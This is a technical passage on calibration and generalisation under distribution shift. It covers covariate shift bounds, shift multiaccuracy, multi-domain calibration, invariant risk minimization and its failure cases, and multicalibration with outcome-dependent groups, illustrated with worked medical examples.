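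A blood test with very finely graded results illustrates the proof. All source patients are healthy and have odd-numbered results, while all target patients have even-numbered results spread over the same range. Each classifier in the class diagnoses everyone below some cutoff, so these classifiers can hardly tell the two populations apart. Covariate shift holds whatever the target patients' outcomes are, because no result occurs in both populations. The learner therefore receives the same data whether the target patients are all healthy or all sick. Any classifier's error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, so it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

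The example violates overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that little would change if a tiny share of the source had even-numbered results. If that share is 0.01%, the density ratio jumps between 0 and 10,000 from one result to the next. The learner would need a very large sample to see any of these patients, and no class of smooth functions or small trees could closely approximate such a ratio. The theorems therefore don't contradict the guarantee for multicalibrated predictors, but they show how much it depends on the assumption that the class contains a close match to the ratio.

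They also apply to real data more than one might expect. When there are far more possible cases than records, source and target samples rarely share a case. Ben-David and colleagues observe that almost any pattern of labels is then consistent with covariate shift, so the learner gains very little from assuming it.

Reweighting has the same weakness. In another of their examples, simplified here, test results are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the source. Patients are healthy if their result is between 0.7 and 0.9 and sick otherwise. The best cutoff diagnoses everyone below 0.7 as sick and is wrong for 10% of patients. All target patients have results above 0.9, so this cutoff diagnoses none of them. Reweighting keeps only source patients with results above 0.9, all of whom are sick, and therefore diagnoses everyone in the target. The learner's data are the same whether the target patients are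 sick or healthy, but reweighting cuts the error from 100% to 0 if they are sick and raises it from 0 to 100% if they are healthy.

In this simplified form, the shift to the healthy target would be concept shift. It formally becomes covariate shift again if, in the top range, the source has only odd-numbered results and the target has only even-numbered ones.

### Shift multiaccuracy

Since no algorithm can avoid depending on λ, a reasonable aim is to make everything else in the error bound as small as possible. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, does this with a version of multiaccuracy for yes-or-no classification. Let the predictor f return 0 or 1, possibly at random, and let C be a class of candidate classifiers. The shift multiaccuracy error of f is

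$$\text{SMAE}(f) = \max_{c \in C}\Big(\Pr_T[f(x) \ne c(x)] - \Pr_S[y \ne c(x)]\Big).$$

If the largest value of P_target(f(x) ≠ c(x)) − P_source(c(x) ≠ y) over all candidates c is near zero, then f disagrees with any candidate that is wrong on 10% of the source on at most roughly 10% of the target. Both probabilities can be estimated without outcomes from the target. When source and target have the same distribution of features, the difference equals the average of c(x)(y − f(x)), with c coded as 1 or −1, which ordinary multiaccuracy keeps small.

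The bound on the target error takes two steps. Let c\* be the candidate with the lowest combined error λ. Wherever f is wrong, either c\* is wrong or f disagrees with c\*, so

$$\Pr_T[y \ne f] \le \Pr_T[y \ne c^*] + \Pr_T[f \ne c^*] \le \Pr_T[y \ne c^*] + \Pr_S[y \ne c^*] + \text{SMAE}(f) = \lambda + \text{SMAE}(f).$$

Stavropoulos also shows that SMAE(f) is at most the ordinary multiaccuracy error on the source plus the discrepancy. The discrepancy is the largest increase, over all candidates, in how often f disagrees with a candidate on the target compared with the source. Training can make the multiaccuracy error negligible, which leaves a bound of λ plus the discrepancy. The classical bound also includes the source error of f. If the populations are identical and the best candidate is wrong 10% of the time, λ is 0.2 and the discrepancy is zero. The classical bound for that candidate is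 then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, while the new bound for a multiaccurate predictor is 0.2.

In the scan example, let f randomly diagnose each patient as sick with probability 0.8 if the finding is present and 0.2 if it is absent. The candidates are "everyone is sick", "everyone is healthy", "sick if the finding is present" and "sick if it is absent". On the source, f has a multiaccuracy error of 0 because its diagnoses have the same distribution as the true outcomes. On the target, f diagnoses 64.4% of patients as healthy and disagrees with "everyone is sick" on those patients. That candidate was wrong for 50% of source patients. The shift multiaccuracy error is the difference between these two rates, 0.144.

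The value of λ depends on outcomes the analyst doesn't have. It is 0.4 under either shift in the table of scans, so the bound is 0.544, well above the actual error of 0.32. If every target patient were sick, λ would be 0.5 and f would be wrong 64.4% of the time, which equals the bound. Stavropoulos proves that for a given f, some set of target outcomes always makes the error equal the bound, so nobody can lower the bound without further assumptions. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) describe related bounds with similar terms in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*. One for regression includes the largest disagreement between the true source and target rules on the source cases, which the analyst can't observe either.

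### Permission to reject

Klivans and colleagues had earlier proposed testable learning with distribution shift, a framework in which the learner either rejects the target or accepts it and returns a classifier. If the learner accepts, the classifier must have low target error, apart from an unavoidable term proportional to λ. The learner must accept with high probability if the target's features have the same distribution as the source's, which rules out a learner that always rejects.

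Stavropoulos instead requires a small shift multiaccuracy error, which lowers the guaranteed target error to λ + ε for a chosen tolerance ε. His learner first trains a multiaccurate f on the source. It then compares averages, such as the average of f(x) times age times blood pressure, between the two populations and rejects if any differ by more than a small threshold. If none do, the discrepancy is small, provided that simple polynomials approximate the candidates well on the source.

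Early versions of this framework allowed the learner to reject after even a tiny shift, which would make it useless in most hospitals. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) added a tolerance for small shifts. Running time is another obstacle. Stavropoulos shows that it must grow at least like d to the power of a constant over ε, so halving ε squares the minimum. This bound applies when the candidates compare a weighted sum of d features with a cutoff and the source features are independent and normally distributed. It covers statistical query algorithms, a broad family that includes most common methods.

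Rejection protects only against shifts in the features. In the smoking example, the two hospitals have identical records, so the learner has to accept. Its guarantee still holds, but the change in risk is part of λ and can't be observed.

The guarantee also concerns classification error, which can stay the same while calibration gets much worse. A doctor who gives the diagnosis to every patient whose scan shows the finding is wrong 20% of the time, both in the source and after the base rate falls to 10%. Over the same shift, the ECE of the original scores rises from 0 to 0.256.

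## Calibration on every training domain and invariant prediction

An analyst with labelled data from several hospitals can check whether a given prediction corresponded to the same outcome rate in all of them. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) propose requiring the same outcome rate in every training domain in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*.

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to equal numbers of patients in two hospitals, and 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other. The score looks calibrated in the pooled data. But the relationship between illness and the features that produced the score seems to differ between the hospitals, and nobody knows what it will be in a third. Such features are spurious. Wald and colleagues give the example of marks that technicians put on X-rays, which can be associated with disease in one hospital but not in another.

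### Two definitions and a lemma

A predictor has multi-domain calibration if, for every training domain d and every value v that f outputs there,

$$E_d[\,y \mid f(x)=v\,] = v.$$

It is an invariant predictor if each score corresponds to the same outcome rate in every training domain where the score occurs:

$$E_d[\,y \mid f(x)=v\,] = E_{d'}[\,y \mid f(x)=v\,].$$

Wald and colleagues prove that a predictor calibrated on every domain is invariant, because the outcome rate at score v is v in all of them. Conversely, an invariant predictor can be calibrated on every domain by replacing each score with the outcome rate at that score.

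For the converse, suppose that in every hospital, 70% of the patients with a score of 0.9 are ill. The predictor is invariant at that score but badly calibrated, and changing the score to 0.7 fixes it in every hospital. If the predictor is invariant at every score, replacing each score with its outcome rate gives a predictor that is calibrated on all the domains. If two old scores get the same new value, the merged cases still have that outcome rate. The replacement can't raise the squared error in any domain, because the best constant prediction for a set of cases is their outcome rate. Relabelling can't fix the score at which 85% of patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other.

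As with ordinary calibration, a predictor can have either property and still be useless, so training has to reward accuracy as well.

The definitions also have a loophole because they compare domains only at shared scores. Suppose 10% of patients are ill in hospital A and 30% in hospital B, and marks on each X-ray show where it was taken. A predictor that gives 0.1 to everyone at A and 0.3 to everyone at B is calibrated on both domains, and it is invariant because no score occurs in both. Yet it relies entirely on the marks. In a third hospital that uses A's marks but where 40% of patients are ill, it would predict 0.1 for everyone.

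Domains resemble the groups in multicalibration, but the features may not identify the domain. If the domains are hospitals, for example, a patient's record may not include which hospital it came from. Patients with identical records can then have different risks in different hospitals, and a predictor that is right for them on average can be wrong in every hospital.

### Mixtures of training domains

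Multi-domain calibration carries over to any mixture of the training domains. Suppose domain d supplies a share π_d of the target's cases. Then

$$\Pr_T[f=v]\;E_T[\,y-v \mid f=v\,] = \sum_d \pi_d \Pr_d[f=v]\;E_d[\,y-v \mid f=v\,].$$

If f is calibrated on each domain, every term on the right is zero, so the left side is zero too. A clinic that draws its patients from three of the training hospitals can use the predictor without knowing what proportion comes from each hospital or estimating a density ratio. If calibration is imperfect, the target's ECE is at most the weighted average of the domains' ECEs.

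The equation still holds if some of the weights are negative, as long as they sum to 1 and the result is a probability distribution. As Wald and colleagues note, calibration therefore extends to any distribution that is a linear combination of the training distributions. This includes some targets well outside the range of the training domains, but the calibration error can be larger there. The bound on the target's ECE becomes the sum over training domains of |π_d| times the domain's ECE. If the target equals 8 times one domain minus 7 times another, the bound is at most 15 times the larger of the two domains' ECEs.

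### Making features look alike is a different goal

"Invariance" also refers to the methods mentioned earlier that train a network to hide where a case came from, but that goal can conflict with calibration. If the network's representation of patients has the same distribution in two hospitals, its average prediction is the same in both. A calibrated predictor's average prediction must equal the base rate in each hospital. If 10% of patients are ill in one hospital and 30% in the other, the predictor can't match both rates, and its average signed errors must differ by 20 percentage points.

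Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, tested this with demographic groups instead of hospitals. They made base rates more unequal by removing half of the positive cases from one group, then trained models with and without alignment. The table shows the difference in average error between two groups, where 0 is best.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Features aligned overall | Features aligned within each outcome |
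| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult census | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Dutch census | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Chest X-rays (edema) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Aligning the features overall made group calibration worse on all four datasets. It also lowered the AUC by 0.10 to 0.19 on the three tabular datasets, but by only 0.01 on the X-rays.

The last column shows results for a milder method, which aligns the features separately among positive cases and among negative cases. This also conflicts with calibration, because a given score then corresponds to a higher risk wherever the disease is more common, as with any label shift. The damage was smaller in these experiments, and the AUC stayed within 0.03 of the AUC from ordinary training.

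The alignment in these experiments was only approximate, and the differences in base rates were partly artificial, but the algebra doesn't depend on either. It applies to hospitals as much as to demographic groups. The two goals differ in how they treat a recorded cause of disease, such as smoking. If smokers are more common in one hospital but have the same risk in both, an invariant predictor can use smoking, whereas a method that makes the hospitals look alike has to hide it.

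### The two-bit example

The simplest test of multi-domain calibration uses two binary features. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) derived it from Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The stable feature represents the digit's shape, and the spurious feature represents its colour.

In every domain, half of the cases have the outcome, and the stable feature agrees with the outcome 75% of the time. The spurious feature agrees with it 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other, and 10% in the new domain. Given the outcome, the two features are independent. If both are positive, the true probability in the first training domain is

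$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.9}{0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1} = 0.964.$$

The table gives this probability for every combination, along with two predictors. The pooled predictor is the one ordinary training would find, given equal amounts of data from the two training domains.

| Stable feature | Spurious feature | Training, 90% | Training, 80% | New, 10% | Pooled predictor | Stable feature alone |
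| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| + | + | 0.964 | 0.923 | 0.250 | 0.944 | 0.75 |
| + | − | 0.250 | 0.429 | 0.964 | 0.346 | 0.75 |
| − | + | 0.750 | 0.571 | 0.036 | 0.654 | 0.25 |
| − | − | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.750 | 0.056 | 0.25 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the pooled predictor follows the spurious feature. It is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the new domain. Predicting from the stable feature alone is right 75% of the time in every domain. When the stable feature is positive, the outcome rate is 0.75 in all three domains, so a predictor that uses only this feature is calibrated in each of them.

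Could a cleverer predictor use the spurious feature and still be calibrated on both training domains? Going through the possibilities shows that it couldn't. No row of the table can have a score to itself, because its true probability differs between the training domains. Each score must therefore cover at least two rows, which leaves only a few arrangements:

- One score for all four rows. The rate is 0.5 in every domain.
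- One score for the rows where the features agree and one for the rows where they disagree. Both rates are 0.5, so this is the same constant predictor.
- One score for each value of the spurious feature. The rate when it is positive is 0.9 in one training domain and 0.8 in the other, so this fails.
- One score for each value of the stable feature. The rates are 0.75 and 0.25 in every domain.

Only the constant predictor and the predictor based on the stable feature remain. The stable-feature predictor has the lower Brier score, 0.1875 against 0.25, so a search for the most accurate predictor that is calibrated on both domains selects it.

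Two training domains are enough here because the new domain is a linear combination of them, 8 times the 80% domain minus 7 times the 90% domain (8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1). Exact calibration on both training domains therefore guarantees calibration on the new one, even though the spurious feature's correlation with the label has reversed.

Approximate calibration guarantees much less than exact calibration. The pooled predictor has an ECE of zero on the pooled data and 0.043 on each training domain, which many analysts would accept. In the new domain its ECE is 0.641, exactly 15 times as high and the maximum under the bound.

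### Invariant risk minimization

Wald and colleagues built on invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues developed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) for problems such as telling cows from camels in photographs. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in green pastures, and 90% in another's, a network can learn to identify cows by the grass, and it then fails on a cow on a beach. The difference between the two percentages suggests that the background is spurious, but ordinary training pools the photographs and discards that difference.

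IRM looks for a representation Φ(x) that allows a single predictor based on it to be optimal in every training domain, and among the representations that qualify, it chooses the one with the lowest training loss. Under squared error or log loss, the best prediction in domain d given Φ(x) = z is the outcome rate E_d[y | Φ(x) = z], so this rate must be the same in every domain where z occurs. If Φ(x) is the prediction f(x) itself, this condition is Wald's definition of an invariant predictor.

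It is hard to enforce this condition directly, because each candidate description poses a new optimisation problem in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler penalty in practice, in a version they call IRMv1. It multiplies all the predictions by a number w and asks whether moving w slightly away from 1 would reduce the loss in any domain:

$$\min_f \; \sum_d \Big[\, \text{loss}_d(f) + \lambda \Big(\tfrac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\text{loss}_d(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2 \Big].$$

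The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With squared error, the derivative is proportional to

$$E_d[\,f(x)\,(f(x)-y)\,].$$

This penalty uses a single average per domain, with each error weighted by the prediction. Errors at different scores can therefore cancel, much as they can under multiaccuracy, whereas calibration requires the average error to be zero at every score.

In the example above, training with the penalty still selects the stable feature. Kamath and colleagues found that a small change in the numbers makes the penalty fail. The stable feature now agrees with the outcome 90% of the time. The spurious feature agrees with it 80% of the time in one training domain, 75% in the other and, as before, 10% in the new domain. The next table gives probabilities for cases where the stable feature is positive, and the other cases are mirror images.

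| | Spurious feature positive | Spurious feature negative | Brier score in new domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True rate, training (80%) | 0.973 | 0.692 | |
| True rate, training (75%) | 0.964 | 0.750 | |
| True rate, new (10%) | 0.500 | 0.988 | |
| Stable feature alone | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.09 |
| Pooled predictor | 0.969 | 0.723 | 0.14 |
| Predictor with zero IRMv1 penalty and lowest training loss | 0.978 | 0.647 | 0.19 |

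The predictor in the last row relies on the spurious feature even more than the pooled predictor does, but its penalty is zero in both training domains. Kamath and colleagues code outcomes as 1 and −1, and on that scale its predictions are 0.956 and 0.294. In the 75% domain, the first is 0.027 too high, and such cases and their mirror images make up 70% of the total. The second is 0.206 too low and covers the other 30%. Weighted by share of cases and prediction, the errors are 0.7 × 0.956 × 0.027 = 0.018 and 0.3 × 0.294 × 0.206 = 0.018, so they cancel in the penalty, although checking calibration at each score would have revealed both.

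Adding any number of training domains doesn't change the result if the spurious feature agrees with the outcome more than 72% of the time in each of them. Strengthening the penalty by raising λ moves the solution steadily from the pooled predictor towards the worse one.

Arjovsky and colleagues warned that a non-invariant predictor could have a penalty of zero, but they expected the search for low training loss to help rule such predictors out. Here that search leads to the flawed predictor, because its training loss is lower than the stable feature's. Their results on Colored MNIST were encouraging, with 66.9% accuracy after the colours reversed, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training. However, Kamath and colleagues point out that the IRM settings were chosen partly by accuracy in the test domain, which is impossible when that domain is unseen. When they trained neural networks on a version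 of Colored MNIST with the new numbers, IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training.

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) responds to this failure by also penalising differences in loss between domains. That helps in the example, where predicting from the stable feature gives a Brier score of 0.09 in both training domains, while the flawed predictor has scores of about 0.075 and 0.085. But equal loss is a stricter requirement than calibration, because even a perfect model has a higher loss in a hospital where outcomes are noisier.

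### Two theorems for linear models

The two-bit example has four kinds of case, so one can check every predictor. Wald and colleagues also proved that multi-domain calibration removes spurious features in two settings with many continuous features, provided the models are linear and the features are normally distributed.

Both theorems rest on assumptions about what causes what. In the lung cancer example, some features, such as smoking, cause the disease. Others are effects of the disease that look the same in every hospital, such as signs of infection on a chest X-ray. The spurious features, such as technicians' marks, also depend on the disease, but in a way that varies by hospital. The hospital can affect how many patients smoke and how technicians mark X-rays, but it cannot affect the disease in any other way, and there are no hidden variables. The analyst doesn't need to know which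 features belong to which type.

In the classification setting, the base rate is the same in every domain. Given the outcome, the stable features have the same normal distribution everywhere, while the spurious features have a mean and covariance matrix that depend on the domain. The predictor applies an invertible function, such as the logistic curve, to a weighted sum of the features. Suppose there are s spurious features and k training domains. If k > 2s and the domains are in general position, a predictor calibrated on all of them gives the spurious features zero weight, so it is also calibrated on every other domain of this type. With 20 spurious features, the condition k > 2s requires at least 41 training domains.

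General position means that the domains differ in enough independent ways. Let μ_i be a vector for the difference in the spurious features between positive and negative cases in domain i, and let Σ_i be their covariance matrix. For every nonzero vector u, the k vectors

$$\begin{bmatrix} \Sigma_i u + \mu_i \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

must span s + 1 dimensions. If nature chose the means and covariances at random from a continuous distribution, the condition would fail with probability zero.

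A case with one stable and one spurious feature shows how the proof works. Suppose the stable feature has a mean of 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, with variance 1. In hospital i, the spurious feature has means μ_i and −μ_i and variance σ_i². The predictor gives the features weights a and b. Its weighted sum is normally distributed in each outcome group, so the log-odds of disease are a straight line in that sum, with a slope of twice the mean divided by the variance. If a score is to mean the same risk in every hospital, that ratio must be some constant c:

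$$\frac{a + b\mu_i}{a^2 + b^2\sigma_i^2} = c \quad \text{for every hospital } i.$$

If b isn't zero, this rearranges to

$$\mu_i = cb\,\sigma_i^2 + \frac{ca^2 - a}{b},$$

so the points (σ_i², μ_i) must all lie on one straight line. Two points always lie on a line, so two hospitals may leave room for a predictor that uses the spurious feature. A third hospital off the line rules it out, which matches the theorem's requirement of more than two domains for one spurious feature. With more spurious features, there are more weights to rule out, and each new domain adds one equation.

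In the regression setting, the distribution of the causes may vary by domain, but the outcome is always the same weighted sum of the causes plus noise. The spurious features are multiples of the outcome plus noise, and the multiples vary by domain. A calibrated linear predictor must give the causes their true weights and the spurious features a weight of zero. With c causes and s spurious features, the theorem requires more than max(c + 2, s) domains if the predictor's mean and variance estimates are both calibrated, and more than c + s + 1 if only the mean estimate is. It also has some technical conditions, including that the average outcome differs between at least two domains.

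In the simplest case, one causal feature equals the outcome apart from noise, and one spurious feature equals μ_i times the outcome plus noise. If the average outcome in hospital i is m_i, a predictor with weights a and b has an average prediction of a·m_i + b·μ_i·m_i. Calibration makes this equal to m_i, so a + bμ_i = 1 in every hospital where m_i isn't zero. Two such hospitals with different values of μ_i force b = 0 and a = 1. The theorem requires more domains because its proof mostly uses a weaker fact, that the relation between prediction and outcome is the same in every domain.

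### Too few domains, or domains that are too similar

With fewer domains, spurious features can combine into something that looks stable. Suppose technicians use two kinds of mark. In hospital A, the first mark is related to disease in the same way as the stable feature above, and the second is pure noise. In hospital B, the roles are reversed. Either mark would be exposed by a comparison of the hospitals, but the sum of the two is equally informative in both. If half of all patients are sick and every feature has variance 1, the predictor with log-odds

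$$2 \times \text{stable feature} + \text{first mark} + \text{second mark}$$

is calibrated in both hospitals. It is also right for 89% of patients, compared with 84% for the stable feature alone, so a search for accuracy would favour it. In a third hospital, where both marks are more common on the X-rays of healthy patients, the errors from the marks can cancel all the information in the stable feature. The predictor is then right half the time, and a score of 0.88 corresponds to a 50% risk.

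Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that this is typical in a model where all the spurious features in a domain have the same variance. Let s be the number of spurious features. If there are at most s training domains and their means are linearly independent, some linear predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower error on the training domains than the best predictor that doesn't use them. IRM therefore needs at least s + 1 domains in this model. Wald and colleagues showed that s + 2 are enough for calibration. The extra domain is there because calibration alone doesn't select for low error.

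Having many domains doesn't help if they all vary in the same way. In the case with one spurious feature, suppose its mean and variance are both 1 in the first hospital, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. These points lie on a line, and the feature adds twice its value to the log-odds in every hospital. The predictor would remain calibrated on a hundred more hospitals on the line but still fail in one where the relation reversed. Similarly, Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of one dataset don't count as different domains. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation.

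Under the theorem, an exact line has probability zero, but real hospitals could easily lie near one, and with limited data the analyst couldn't tell the difference. Kamath and colleagues show how sensitive the exact conditions are with three domains in which the stable feature agrees with the outcome 75% of the time. They changed each percentage by half a point or less, as sampling noise might, and then only the constant predictor had an IRMv1 penalty of exactly zero in all three. In practice the analyst has to tolerate small violations, and the two-bit example shows how much they can matter.

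Some families of domains need far fewer training domains. Kamath and colleagues proved that if there are finitely many kinds of case, and their probabilities depend on the domain through a sufficiently smooth (analytic) formula, then almost any two domains are enough to determine all the invariant predictors for the family. The two-bit domains meet these conditions. Without such a formula, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough, because the probabilities can start to vary differently just outside the range those domains cover.

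*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, 2025) assumes instead that the training domains are a random sample from the same population of domains as the new one. This seems reasonable for a new hospital much like the training hospitals, but less so for one in another country. The paper also concerns accuracy, not calibration.

Adding domains also has a drawback. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that each new domain can only shrink the set of invariant features, so a feature that works well in nine out of ten hospitals must be discarded.

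### Nonlinear models

Counting equations and weights doesn't work for flexible models such as neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to prove a nonlinear version of their theorem but couldn't. Rosenfeld and colleagues then showed what can go wrong by constructing a predictor that uses only stable features in the regions where nearly all of the training data lie. Everywhere else, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model and uses the spurious features too.

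With many spurious features, almost no training cases fall outside those regions. The formula in their theorem implies that, with 1,000 spurious features, the share of training cases outside them can be less than one in 10 trillion. In a new domain where the spurious features have a sufficiently different mean, almost every case falls outside them. If the spurious relation also reverses strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

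Calibration offers no better protection than IRM and the similar methods that Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote about. The predictor they construct has the same scores as a good invariant predictor on practically all the training data, so its calibration on every training domain is practically the same. Their construction requires that the new domain barely overlap with the old ones, and multicalibration has no guarantee in that case either. They also prove only that such a predictor exists. Ordinary training may never find it, but a test on the training domains couldn't rule it out.

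### A domain that changes the outcome

All of this assumes that the domain affects the outcome only through the recorded causes. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly have to assume that the expected outcome, given its direct causes, is the same in every domain. If the stable feature in the two-bit example agreed with the outcome only 60% of the time in the new domain, the predictions of 0.75 and 0.25 would both be off by 0.15, and data from the training domains could not reveal this.

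A change in the base rate can do the same. In the earlier example of a finding on a scan, the risk for patients with the finding fell from 0.80 to 0.31 when the disease became rarer. If an analyst has training hospitals from both before and after the change, no predictor based on the scan is calibrated on both, so the analyst can detect the problem. If the disease is equally common in all the training hospitals, the original predictor is calibrated on all of them but fails in a new hospital with a different base rate.

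Even if calibration carries over to a new domain, accuracy may not. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of domains in which each of two features gives an invariant predictor. The second feature is informative only when it isn't zero. It is rarely zero in the training domains, so IRM selects the predictor that uses it, but in some new domains it is zero for almost everyone. The predictor stays calibrated there but barely distinguishes people who have the outcome from those who don't.

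Wald and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only linear models and assume unlimited data from each domain. They regard the theorems as motivation for training models to be calibrated on several domains, not as a full justification, and they expect the approach to fail in some cases.

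## Groups defined by features and outcomes together

Wu and colleagues connected multicalibration with multi-domain calibration by letting a group function depend on the outcome as well as the features. A group can then be, for example, "patients whose X-ray marks match their diagnosis", which nobody could identify from the features alone. An analyst can still audit a predictor on such groups because the source records include outcomes, although the predictor itself uses only the features.

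### A domain as a group function

A predictor f is multicalibrated for a joint group function h(x, y) if, at every score v,

$$E_S[\,h(x,y)\,(y - v) \mid f(x)=v\,] = 0.$$

Suppose the source pools several training domains. The density ratio of domain d, relative to the whole pool, is

$$h_d(x,y) = \frac{p_d(x,y)}{p_S(x,y)} = \frac{\Pr[d \mid x,y]}{\Pr[d]}.$$

The second form follows from Bayes' rule. It is the probability that a case with these features and this outcome came from domain d, divided by the probability that a random case did. This ratio depends on both the features and the outcome y, unless the domains differ only by covariate shift, in which case y cancels.

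In the two-bit example, the spurious feature agrees with the outcome in 90% of cases in one training domain and 80% in the other, so in an equal pool it agrees in 85%. The density ratio of the 90% domain to the pool is 0.90/0.85 = 1.06 for cases where the feature agrees with the outcome and 0.10/0.15 = 0.67 for cases where it disagrees. Two cases with identical features therefore get different weights if their outcomes differ.

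Weighting by this ratio turns an average over the pool into an average over the domain, as it did under covariate shift:

$$\Pr_S[f=v]\;E_S[\,h_d\,(y-v) \mid f=v\,] = \Pr_d[f=v]\;E_d[\,y-v \mid f=v\,].$$

If one side is zero at every score, the other is too. A predictor is therefore multicalibrated for all the ratios h_d exactly when it is calibrated on every training domain. Calibration on every training domain also makes the predictor invariant.

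The pooled predictor from the two-bit example shows why the group function has to include the outcome. It gives every case the true probability in the pooled data, so its error is zero in any audit based on features alone. Auditing it with the density ratio of the 90% domain gives an error of 0.043, which is the predictor's ECE in that domain.

### No gain from relabelling

The class of group functions isn't limited to the training domains. It can contain the density ratio of any target the analyst wants to cover, although in practice it is hard to write down the ratio for a population that nobody has sampled. Wu and colleagues prove that if the class contains the density ratio of every target in some set, and f has a multicalibration error of at most α on the source, then for every target T in the set

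$$R_T(f) \;\le\; \min_g R_T(g \circ f) + 2\sqrt{\alpha}.$$

Here R_T is the squared error on T, g is any rule that replaces each score with another, and α is on the squared scale.

To see why, note that moving from the squared scale to the absolute scale takes a square root, so the predictor's ECE on T is at most √α. The best relabelling replaces each score with the outcome rate at that score, which lowers the squared error by the average squared gap between the two. No gap exceeds 1, so the average squared gap is at most the average gap, which is the ECE. (This argument gives √α, without the factor of 2.)

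The bound can be very loose. The pooled predictor has a multicalibration error of 0.0028 for the two training domains, so the theorem allows relabelling to lower its squared error by up to 0.11. The actual gain in either domain is about 0.003.

The guarantee covers only relabelling, so a predictor that no relabelling can improve may still be far from the best one available. In the domain where the spurious feature agrees with the outcome 10% of the time, predicting from the stable feature gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and no relabelling lowers it. A predictor that also used the reversed spurious feature would score 0.080.

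Under covariate shift, the true probability is the best predictor in every target, so a single predictor can in principle be best in all of them. The best predictor differs between targets under concept shift, but a single predictor can still satisfy the theorem's weaker guarantee.

A second theorem concerns predictors built on a representation Φ(x), such as a subset of the features. Let D be the smallest domain's share of the pool.

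- If the predictor's multicalibration error for the domains' density ratios is at most α, then in every domain its squared error is within 2√α of the best predictor based on Φ. This requires the predictor to give different scores to different values of Φ. Otherwise it could ignore useful information in Φ, and no relabelling of its scores would recover it.
- If the predictor's squared error is within α of the best predictor based on Φ in every domain, its multicalibration error is at most √(α/D).

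The share D matters because a domain's density ratio can be as large as 1/D, so a small domain can get large weights. A direct calculation improves the second bound to α/D whenever α is below D. If α = 0.0001 and the smallest domain supplies 10% of the data, the bound is 0.001 instead of 0.032.

Wald and colleagues had proved the exact version of this equivalence for a list of domains. The new theorem also covers predictors that are only approximately calibrated, as all real predictors are.

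### When no predictor qualifies

With groups based on features alone, some predictor always satisfies the conditions, because the true probability does. With joint groups there may be none. Wu and colleagues give the example of a class that contains the constant 1 and the function h(x, y) = y. Multicalibration for the constant means E[y | f = v] = v. Multicalibration for y means

$$E[\,y^2 \mid f=v\,] = v\,E[\,y \mid f=v\,] = v^2,$$

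so the outcome has zero variance among cases with the same score. For a yes-or-no outcome, every score would have to be 0 or 1, and always right. Both functions are needed for this. With h = y alone, a predictor could give everyone a score of 1, since y(y − 1) is zero whether y is 0 or 1.

The example is label shift in another form. When the disease rate in the scan example fell from 50% to 10%, the density ratio was 0.2 for sick patients and 1.8 for healthy ones, or 1.8 − 1.6y. A class that contains this ratio and the constant 1 imposes the same conditions as one that contains 1 and y, so no imperfect predictor can be calibrated both before and after the change. At both scores, 0.8 and 0.2, the average of y(y − v) is 0.16, so the ECE in the target is 1.6 × 0.16 = 0.256.

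A similar problem arises if the analyst wants protection for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the source. The corresponding class contains every function with values between 0 and 10. If these functions may depend on the outcome, the class includes the constant function 1 and the function y, so the analyst can achieve only approximate multicalibration.

In other cases the joint groups rule out the true conditional average but allow a different predictor. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, one feature causes the outcome and the other is an effect of it:

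$$y = x_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = y + \varepsilon_2.$$

Suppose the two noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. The most accurate predictor is then (x₁ + x₂)/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. The distribution of x₁ doesn't affect this result, because x₁ is known when predicting y. This predictor fails the multicalibration condition for the group function y − x₂, because the average of the group function times the prediction error is 0.5 rather than 0. Predicting x₁ alone satisfies the condition, because its error is ε₁, which is independent of y − x₂ = −ε₂, but its mean squared error is 1, twice as high.

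### Which shifts a predictor can survive

The group functions for which a given predictor is multicalibrated form a linear space, because if the condition holds for two functions, it holds for any weighted sum of them. This is also why calibration carried over to the new domain in the two-bit example.

For a predictor that is calibrated on the source, a function h belongs to the space exactly when

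$$\text{Cov}_S\big(h(x,y),\, y \mid f(x)=v\big) = 0 \quad \text{at almost every score } v.$$

Among cases with the same score, the weights can't favour one outcome over another. For continuous densities, Wu and colleagues prove that the space consists of all weighted sums of the density ratios of distributions where relabelling can't improve the predictor. Adding functions from outside the space would rule this predictor out.

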